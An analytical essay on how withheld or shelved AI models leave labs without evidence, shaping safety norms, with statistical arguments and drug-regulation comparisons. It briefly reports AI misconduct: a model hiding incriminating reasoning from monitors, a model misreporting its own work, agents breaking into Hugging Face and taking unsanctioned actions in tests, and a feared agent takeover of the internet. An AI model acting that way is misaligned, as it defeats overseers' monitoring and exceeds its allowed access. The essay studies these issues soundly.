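The flags also depend on what the monitor can see. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, which monitors read. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 70% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean

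$$0.5 \times \frac{0.90}{0.70} \approx 0.64$$

times as much misbehaviour, a reduction of 36% and not 50%. To cancel the improvement entirely, the monitor would have to be only half as good at catching Astra. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so a real improvement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

Finally, once the new model does something that the old one didn't, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. A real user might have corrected the new model, given it a password or quit. The lab can have another model play the user, but then the result depends partly on how well that model imitates a user.

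### Selected users, rivals and sibling models

When a lab gives a model to selected users, it produces real outcomes because people outside the lab use the model for work they care about. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users some days later. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved one customer at a time.

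Giving a model only to selected users provides good evidence about its benefits and about accidents that could happen to anyone, but poor evidence about misuse, because the lab or the government chose these users for being trustworthy. If 1 person in 10,000 would use a model for crime, a few thousand carefully vetted staff at large companies may well include nobody who would. We would therefore expect a trial without misuse whether or not the model is dangerous in general use.

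Labs could learn more from staggered releases by choosing part of the order at random. Suppose 200 customers have passed the same security check, and a lottery gives 100 of them access a month before the others. The lab can then compare the two groups' security incidents and output over that month, knowing that trustworthiness isn't the reason for any difference. This wouldn't work for a model too risky to give to any of the 200, and the lab would miss harms to people outside the customer companies unless someone looked for them.

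A rival's release of a comparable model may be the only way to see how the general public uses similar abilities. It works best as evidence about demand, or about whether an ability is useful to criminals at all. It is nearly useless for studying a fault such as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work, because that fault depends on how OpenAI trained that model. Rivals may also have different safeguards. Axios reported that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

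Once a rival has released a similar model, a lab that withholds its own prevents less harm and denies users less benefit. A lab that cites the rival's smooth release as evidence that it was too cautious should also accept that withholding its model deprived the public of less than it seemed to.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from the same generation. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists prices at which GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much per unit of text as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol's record with users could help researchers understand the shelved model if the two had similar training and showed the same faults in tests. But if GPT-6.1 Sol passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, its good behaviour in public would be weak evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

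### Testing a saved model later

A lab that keeps a shelved model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can go on testing the model for years. A later team can use better tests and try them on released models first. For example, a new honesty test might give poor scores to the three out of ten older models that went on to mislead many users, and good scores to the other seven. A poor score for GPT-6.1 Astra on that test would then mean much more than the model's original result. The team could also add the same Codex instructions to both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to see whether the later model's fixes would have worked on the earlier one.

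To test an unreleased model properly years later, the lab would have to keep more than the weights. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and monitors, so a model tested without them in 2028 would not be the product that OpenAI planned to sell in October 2026. Even if the lab kept a complete copy, programmers will have fixed many of the security flaws the model might have exploited, and its likely users will have moved on to better models. Later tests can reduce the uncertainty about the model's tendencies, but they can't show what people would have done with it at the time.

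### GPT-2 and the first Claude

A lab's caution seems easier to judge when it delayed or restricted a release, because the model or a closely related one eventually reaches the public. The effects of that release are good evidence of what an earlier release would have done if the lab waited only a few weeks and changed little, but poor evidence if it spent a year making changes.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model.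 OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the models, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version about half its size that was already public.

OpenAI eventually released the same GPT-2 model it had withheld, and people were only modestly better prepared for it after nine months. The absence of visible disaster after November is therefore fair evidence that a February release would not have caused one either. Later events largely refuted the fear of a wave of fake text, although some misuse may have gone unnoticed because spam is hard to trace to GPT-2. OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in how researchers should handle risky models. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't show whether that experiment was worthwhile, but the delay had few drawbacks.

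Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude in 2022 is harder to judge. Anthropic trained the model that spring and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it because it was concerned about speeding up AI progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and a race to release chatbots followed. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

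The success of ChatGPT, a comparable release by a rival, suggests that an earlier Claude might have attracted a great many users, so Anthropic gave up a potentially large commercial lead by waiting. It also makes Anthropic's fear of starting a race look reasonable. But the race began anyway about half a year later, so Anthropic can at most have delayed it. We don't know whether Claude would have had the same effect, since ChatGPT was free and very easy to use and Anthropic might have launched something less accessible. We also don't know whether a few extra months before the race made anyone safer.

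### Withholding models that are good at hacking

More recent cases mostly concern models that can find and exploit security flaws. A lab that withholds such a model believes that the model has a dangerous ability and that people would use it to do serious damage if they had access. Later evidence can often show whether the model has the ability, but seldom whether people would have done the damage, because the lab's precautions are meant to prevent it.

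Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not "rule out" critical hacking abilities. By the time of the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model had them, so it was right to take the possibility seriously. But the public version had stronger protections and lacked the model's most powerful hacking functions, so we can't tell from its record since then what an unrestricted release in August would have done.

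Anthropic faced the same problem in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported that the model had found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. If so, the ability it cited was at least partly real.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. This does not show that the April restriction was unnecessary, because Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and defenders had had two months to repair software with Mythos Preview's help. If Fable 5's release went smoothly, the restriction may be why. A critic could fairly object that this reasoning would excuse any delay, since a restriction could never be judged a mistake if it got the credit whenever nothing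 went wrong.

Anthropic's partners could supply some of the missing evidence. If they recorded each serious flaw they found with Mythos Preview and when they fixed it, researchers could count how many were still open in April and closed by June. They could then check how many of those flaws attackers could have found with the tools available in April. A large number of flaws that only Mythos Preview could find and exploit would support the restriction, while only a few would suggest that an earlier release with Fable 5's safeguards would have carried little extra risk. Researchers still wouldn't know how many criminals would have tried to exploit the flaws.

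The case for delay is strongest when a lab can't reverse the release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released its downloadable models that August. Because the wait was so short, their record since then is a reasonable guide to what would have happened after a July release, unless the extra tests led OpenAI to change the models. Altman's argument didn't depend on the tests finding a problem, since a few weeks' delay can be worthwhile when a lab is unsure about a model and can't take it back, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

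## How missing outcomes affect safety norms

When a lab delays or shelves a model, the decision affects what that lab and others will accept next time. A safety norm is a shared standard for what labs may train or release. Labs put some norms in writing. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before releasing any model with "High" ability in areas such as hacking. Other norms are habits, such as giving a powerful model to selected partners first.

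Labs also copy norms from each other. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that its safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's policy informed some of its criteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. A norm can therefore spread because job candidates like it, before anyone knows whether it prevents harm.

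### The argument, premise by premise

The case that missing outcomes distort norms runs as follows:

1. Labs revise their norms in the light of experience.
2. Most of that experience comes from released models.
3. Released models had already passed a safety screen.
4. Labs therefore have little experience of what the models that failed the screen would have done.
5. Labs treat the experience they do have as a guide to those models anyway.
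6. Their norms therefore drift away from the ones they would choose if they could see every outcome.

Labs do revise norms in response to experience. OpenAI gave the past year's "research and deployment" as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2025. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends setting safeguards now and strengthening them by "learning from experience". A lack of experience can also hold norms back. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that while AI still looked like an ordinary technology, it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that it needed more than a hands-off approach.

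Theory also shapes safety norms. In 2025 OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which none of its models had reached, and committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that "have never been realized". According to OpenAI, it relied on tests when it decided in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the decision did not require an attack at that level to happen first.

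The premise that experience comes mostly from released models is now much weaker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which started a broader shift in how labs think about scaling safely, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The same article mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every leading lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

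Accidents like these show what models do without being told to, but not what criminals would do with a model or how much ordinary customers would benefit from it, so the premise still holds for misuse and benefits. It also holds better for norms that labs share than for one lab's private judgement. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about test results and its reasons for release, but only for major deployments, so other labs can expect to learn less about the models it declines to release.

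Released models had passed a safety screen, but for years there may have been no dangerous models for it to catch. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had until then been confident that its models were safe to release because their abilities were limited, and that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or hacking. If so, a clean safety record up to 2025 is poor evidence that the screen works or that the more capable models that followed are safe.

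The argument depends most on labs treating the outcomes they have seen as a guide to the ones they haven't. A lab that admitted it didn't know what its declined models would have done would be ignorant but not biased, and OpenAI's footnote comes close to admitting this. Bias enters when someone uses a clean record to argue for a change. Suppose a lab has considered 36 models, released 30 and declined 6, and has seen no serious harm. One employee concludes that the rules are too strict, while another concludes that they are working. The record supports neither conclusion, because it would look the same whether all 6 declined models were dangerous or none were.

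### How norms become too lax

When a refusal prevents harm, there is no victim, no repair bill and no date on which the attack would have taken place. The delayed products and idle staff that result from the refusal are visible within weeks. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It could estimate the extra computing that its monitoring used, but it had no way to produce a matching figure for the break-ins that the standards would prevent. In any later argument about whether to keep the standards, only their opponents will have figures to cite.

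Even actual harm may be discounted if it is small. Amodei points out that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because nobody got hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast may be wrong, but he is right that the size of the damage is a bad measure of how serious the incident was, because the damage depended on what the agents were able to do at the time, and the same fault in their behaviour could reappear in a stronger model.

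Labs have loosened some safety norms. Axios reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then softened that language in February 2026. The article gives no reason for the change, and competition could explain it as easily as an absence of past incidents. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, on the grounds that it didn't meet the framework's criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a lab has to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. If a lab waits for visible harm before tracking a risk, successful prevention removes the evidence that would prompt it to start.

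Many people who think labs are too lax blame the incentives more than the evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investment will produce the worst possible outcomes. Karpf is unwilling to let Amodei set the pace of development, since his company was winning that race and preparing to go public. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems altogether. Some of the labs' own staff partly agree about the incentives, and 1,386 employees of AI companies stated in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

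### How norms become too cautious

A decision not to proceed is also very hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI was wrong to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, no event will ever show it. People tend to see GPT-2 as an example of excessive fear only because OpenAI eventually released the model and little happened.

When a lab decides against something, the benefits it gives up are as invisible as the harm it prevents. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so his family knows that an earlier cure could have saved him. If a lab holds back a model that would have sped up medical research by six months, nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, so the lab gets no complaints from them or their families.

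Safety rules can also accumulate. After an accident, a lab adds a rule, and if no similar accident follows, the rule appears to have worked. To find out whether it was necessary, someone would have to relax it and take the blame if something went wrong. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which people who avoid something after a bad experience never learn whether they misjudged it, except that a whole industry can stop collecting the evidence at once.

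Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, took the opposite view from Aguirre's in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that any slowing of AI will cost lives. Less sweeping versions of this view are common inside the labs. Amodei still thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against hackers, but also proposes limits on superintelligence.

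Excessive caution may make people less careful later. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that in 2023 and 2024 some prominent people demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. A sincere warning looks much like a false alarm when the predicted harm never occurs, even if precautions prevented it.

### Which error prevails

The outcome depends largely on who feels the harm and who feels the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society a benefit $B$ and has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$. Society gains on average if $B > pH$. But a lab gives weight to only a share $b$ of the benefit and a share $h$ of the harm, because it doesn't see or doesn't bear the rest. It therefore releases the model if

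$$p < \frac{b}{h} \times \frac{B}{H}$$

If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, society should accept a risk of up to 5%. A lab that counts 40% of the benefit, through sales, and 10% of the harm, because most victims are strangers, will accept a risk of up to 20%. A lab that counts 10% of the benefit and 40% of the harm will refuse anything above 1.25%. These shares are invented, but they show that overlooking prevented harm and overlooking forgone benefits cancel out only if the lab overlooks the same share of each.

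Labs seem more likely to be too lax than too cautious with their main commercial models, because sales are large and immediate, rivals are close behind, and much of the possible damage would fall on people who aren't customers. Labs are more likely to be too cautious when a product would earn little and could badly embarrass the company, or when it would mainly benefit outsiders, as a free research tool would. A recent accident also changes the balance between laxity and caution for a while, because it makes one kind of harm vivid. OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 were much more cautious than a theory based only on sales would predict.

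A lax safety norm won't last long if a bad model causes obvious damage within days and investigators can trace the damage to that model. But if the damage is rare, slow or hard to trace, a lab can go on releasing such models for years with an apparently good record.

### Thirty releases without serious harm

A clean record does carry some information, and statisticians have a simple way to measure it. Suppose a lab has released 30 similar, independent models and none has caused serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest rate that still gives the record at least a 5% chance is

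$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

After $n$ cases without an event, a common shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's true rate at $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for doctors, attributes the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a given complication. For the lab's 30 releases without serious harm, the limit is about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the lab would still have about a 21% chance of seeing no serious harm.

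Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a cautious upper limit as an estimate in later calculations can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a lab has made 300 clean releases with an old safeguard and 30 with a new one. The upper limits are 1% and 10%, so a lab that used them as forecasts would keep the old safeguard even if its engineers had excellent reasons to think the new one was better. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with the analyst's other knowledge, including expert opinion and evidence from similar cases. That advice suits AI labs, but it makes the answer depend heavily on judgement. Even two standard "neutral" starting assumptions give different average estimates after 30 clean releases, 3.1% and 1.6%.

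The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. AI releases are not independent, because one lab's models share training methods and tests, so a fault that the tests miss may be present in all of them. If the 30 releases were updates of 6 underlying models, and all updates of the same model were either safe or unsafe together, the upper limit would be about 39%. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk is probably changing too.

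Declined models lie outside even these limits, because the 10% applies only to models that passed the screen. For the 6 that the lab declined, the possible rate still runs from 0% to 100%. Putting the two groups together, the upper limit for all 36 is

$$\frac{30 \times 10\% + 6 \times 100\%}{36} = 25\%$$

If the lab continues until it has released 300 models without serious harm and declined 60, the limit falls to 1% for released models but stays at 100% for declined ones. The combined figure is still 17.5%. The lab has learned a lot about models that pass its current screen, but it still can't use its record to test a looser one.

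### How the least cautious lab produces the evidence

A model that one lab decides not to release may have a close equivalent at another lab. If any lab releases its version, everyone sees an outcome, so the evidence tends to come from the lab with the lowest standards.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the underlying problem. Several agents can each take some action that affects everyone, and each acts if it judges the result to be good overall. Their judgements contain honest errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it takes only one agent who is too optimistic for the harm to occur. With $N$ agents, each with an independent probability $p$ of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

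$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If five labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous type of model, the chance that at least one releases it is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With ten labs, it would be 65%. This can happen even if none of the labs is reckless or greedy. Commercial motives would raise each lab's chance above 10%.

The result depends heavily on the labs making their mistakes independently. Labs use similar tests, hire from each other and read the same research, so they may make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, the chance would fall back to 10%, but in those cases all five would release the model.

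The wrongful release then affects safety norms. Suppose that such a model, once released, has a 20% chance of causing serious harm in its first year. Out of 100 such situations, at least one lab releases the model in 41. Serious harm follows in about 8 of these and not in the other 33. In those 33, the four or fewer labs that held back will seem too cautious, even though they were right. Over many such cases, the 8 disasters should correct this impression, but labs may face only a few decisions of this kind, and even one disaster could do enormous damage.

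Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent can guard against error by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour of acting. A lab in that position has probably overestimated the benefits or missed a danger. In their model, the true value of an action varies around zero, and each agent's error is typically about as large as that variation. If there are two agents, each should act only if its own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. They also recommend that agents share evidence and follow a majority vote if they still disagree.

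Some agents may be unable to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote on the action that included only capable agents would leave out these sceptics. The same could happen with AI norms if the companies at the frontier write them, since a developer that decided years ago not to build frontier models would have no say.

Critics dispute how much the curse matters. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it isn't a flaw in collective action as such, and that people often mistakenly apply it to all agents. The correction described above supports this, though it requires labs to know roughly how many others face the same choice and how they will behave. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession in the original paper, that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals defying their contemporaries.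 Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may just be more memorable than failures. History also contains few records of people who had a harmful idea and quietly dropped it, so it is missing the same kind of outcomes as the labs' own records.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker reason for caution when the declined model would have been beneficial. If each of five labs independently has a 50% chance of releasing a worthwhile type of model, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. One lab's excessive caution therefore seldom keeps that type of model from the public, and the cautious lab can learn of its mistake from the others' releases. A norm that all five labs obey prevents a single lab from wrongly releasing a model, but if the norm is too strict, no lab releases a model that could provide evidence of this.

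The reverse problem occurs when an action needs everyone's agreement, because any single agent can block it. If five labs must all agree to a worthwhile slowdown and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the slowdown fails 41% of the time. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman had presented three proposals for pacing the industry to OpenAI's staff, and predicted that the company would struggle to get all the leading developers to agree. As long as each lab can release a model alone but can slow the field only with the others, the curse favours less caution in both decisions.

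### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a written rule that links its own standards to those of a less cautious lab. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

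- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it promised to revise the framework in light of that summer's events.

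The clause has a reasonable basis. Once attackers can use a rival's poorly protected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before but still cause refused requests and delays for users. The clause also treats the rival's release as making the world more dangerous, which is more careful than taking a quiet few months as proof of safety. By the same calculation as for the 30 releases, a single release without serious harm is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of up to 95%.

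Even so, the clause could let one lab's mistake lower standards at other labs. There may be a 41% chance that one of five labs wrongly releases a dangerous type of model. If the other four all had such a clause, they would then have grounds to relax their own standards, as long as each stayed somewhat stricter than the least cautious lab. If that lab lowered its standards again, the others could lower theirs too.

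The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it depends on a counterfactual estimate. Suppose the rival's model leads to 10 serious attacks a year. OpenAI's model would add 1 with its full safeguards or 3 with reduced ones, so relaxing them would raise the total from 11 to 13. OpenAI would have to forecast these numbers before relaxing anything, and the framework doesn't specify whether an 18% increase is "meaningful". The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the stricter safeguards if the rival improves its own.

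Outsiders can more easily check the condition about public acknowledgement. If OpenAI kept to it, they would at least learn when the company had lowered a standard because of a rival. The clause requires an announcement only when OpenAI makes a change, so they wouldn't learn when it had considered lowering a standard and decided against it.

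## What records of refusals have achieved in other fields

Outsiders know far more about refusals in some other fields than at AI labs. Drug companies, drug regulators, mortgage lenders and governments that license nuclear exports must record some of the options that failed or that they turned down. These records have exposed hidden results, shown how many refusals there were and helped decision-makers consult each other. But they have never shown what would have happened if a refused option had gone ahead.

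| System | Who reports | Who sees the record | What was missing before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of drug trials (US) | Whoever runs the trial | Anyone | Unrecorded plans, unshared results |
| Published drug rejections (US, EU) | The regulator | Anyone, after the removal of trade secrets | Unshared reasons |
| Mortgage data (US) | Lenders | Regulators; the public sees a less detailed version | Unrecorded and unshared refusals |
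| Notices of refused nuclear exports | Governments | Other member governments | Coordination |

### The lorcainide trial

In 1980, researchers in Nottingham tested lorcainide, a drug meant to steady the heartbeat, on people with suspected heart attacks. They randomly assigned 48 patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo, according to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*. Within six weeks, 9 of the lorcainide patients (19%) and 1 of the placebo patients (2%) had died.

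In the sixth week, 8% of the lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe disturbances of rhythm, compared with 38% of the placebo patients, so the drug seemed to work. But by then the researchers had recordings for only 58 of the original 95 patients, and those 58 did not include the patients who had died.

The researchers attributed the extra deaths to chance. They had some reason to think so, because only ten patients died in total and they hadn't designed the trial to measure survival. But if lorcainide had no effect on survival, a gap that large would turn up in only about 1 in 100 such trials.

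*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of hidden trial results, recounts that the developer of lorcainide dropped the drug for commercial reasons and that the trial results stayed unpublished until 1993. In the meantime, doctors widely prescribed other drugs of the same class. A much larger American trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, then found that two of those drugs were killing people. It reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. When the lorcainide researchers published their results, they wrote that their trial "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

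A small trial of a different drug would have been a good reason to start a large survival trial in the early 1980s, though it could not have settled whether the whole class was dangerous. The American survival trial didn't begin until 1986. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* that these drugs killed more Americans than combat did in Korea or Vietnam. That estimate is rough, but a delay of even a year or two could have led to many deaths.

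The deaths in the lorcainide trial had been counted but not shared. A public list of abandoned drugs that gave only the reason for each decision would not have helped, because "commercial reasons" was apparently true and did not reveal the deaths. In the same way, an AI lab's note that it shelved a model because of cost could leave out a bad safety result.

### Declaring the aim of a trial in advance

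Congress ordered a public registry of drug trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Whoever runs a trial enters its design and its primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. Without that entry, researchers can measure many things and report whichever came out best. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is

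$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined how trial results changed once registration became normal. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

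Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have looked like successes.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop:

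- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug has more trouble beating an established treatment than a placebo. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo, so this explains little.
- **Less industry influence.** Drug companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely.
- **Fewer good drugs.** Kaplan and Irvin doubted this because regulators had already approved all the treatments.
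- **Better ordinary care.** If patients already do well, a new treatment has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accepted that this could be part of the answer.
- **More control by the institute.** It was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials also more often counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, which are harder to reduce than blood pressure. Fourteen of the earlier trials and 21 of the later ones counted such events, based on a rough sorting of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list. Among those trials, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in what the trials measured doesn't account for the drop.

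Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so nobody can separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The 8% looks low compared with other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counts 33 of 120 such trials (28%) that significantly favoured the treatment, so the institute may have been testing unusually doubtful treatments. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but not necessarily most of it.

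### Who obeys the reporting rule

Since a 2007 law, US rules have also required the people responsible for a clinical trial to report its results. They must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of finishing data collection for the primary outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

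In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due. Only 41% had results on the registry by the deadline, and 64% had them by the time of the check. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at that time the government had apparently never imposed one.

Compliance seems to be much better when a company wants something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for 10% of the 101 older trials that the 2007 law didn't cover and for all 41 newer trials that it did. Among trials without a positive result, 10 of the 29 older ones and none of the 6 newer ones went unpublished. Six is a very small sample, and because all of these drugs won approval,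 the comparison can't show what companies do with trials of drugs they abandon.

The law also has gaps in its coverage of abandoned drugs. It exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, and until 2017 it did not require results to be posted for drugs that never reached the market, such as lorcainide. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on the registry in July 2024 fell outside the requirement to post results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

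Voluntary reporting hasn't filled those gaps. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, 1,468 trials that leading British universities had registered on the American site had no summary results there. That was about nine in ten of the trials whose results were due by the usual standard. US law as then applied covered only 4 of the 1,468, although a court ruling that February had extended it to more of the older trials. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

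Even when researchers report their work, they may report it differently in different places. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74%. Nobody could have spotted these discrepancies without the second record, though a discrepancy doesn't show which version is right.

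### What drug companies leave out about rejections

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For decades the FDA kept these letters confidential, and companies chose what to tell the public.

FDA staff were able to compare the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' press releases about them. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, split 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 into 687 statements. The press releases matched only 93 of these, or 14%. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the related press releases mentioned this.

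The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites the study's finding that companies' press releases left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. Companies did hardly better on these main issues than on complaints about labelling or factory paperwork, which we wouldn't expect a press release to repeat in full.

Companies disclose even less about applications that the FDA turns away before a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

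The FDA began publishing rejection letters in bulk in July 2025. Fierce Biotech's *FDA moves to publish drug rejection letters in real time* points out that the first batch of more than 200 covered only drugs the agency eventually approved. Because of this survivorship bias, anyone who studied that batch alone might have concluded that every rejected drug succeeds in the end. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal details but not the company's name. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never before had access to such letters for drugs that remained unapproved.

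The policy has been unstable since then. The law firm Arnold & Porter had objected in *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) that the FDA had long treated the letters as confidential, like the rest of an unapproved application. *An Incomplete Response* (2026), a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the campaign group 1Day Sooner, reports that the FDA paused publication in April 2026 after another law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug maker. The FDA formally confirmed the pause in July, then resumed publication within days. On 2 October it repeated its commitment to openness about its decisions, but by 12 November it seemed to have paused publication again, as Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

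It is too early to say whether the letters help other companies avoid the same mistakes, which was one of the FDA's stated aims. The studies by Lurie, Chahal and their colleagues measure how much was hidden, but not the effects of publishing the letters.

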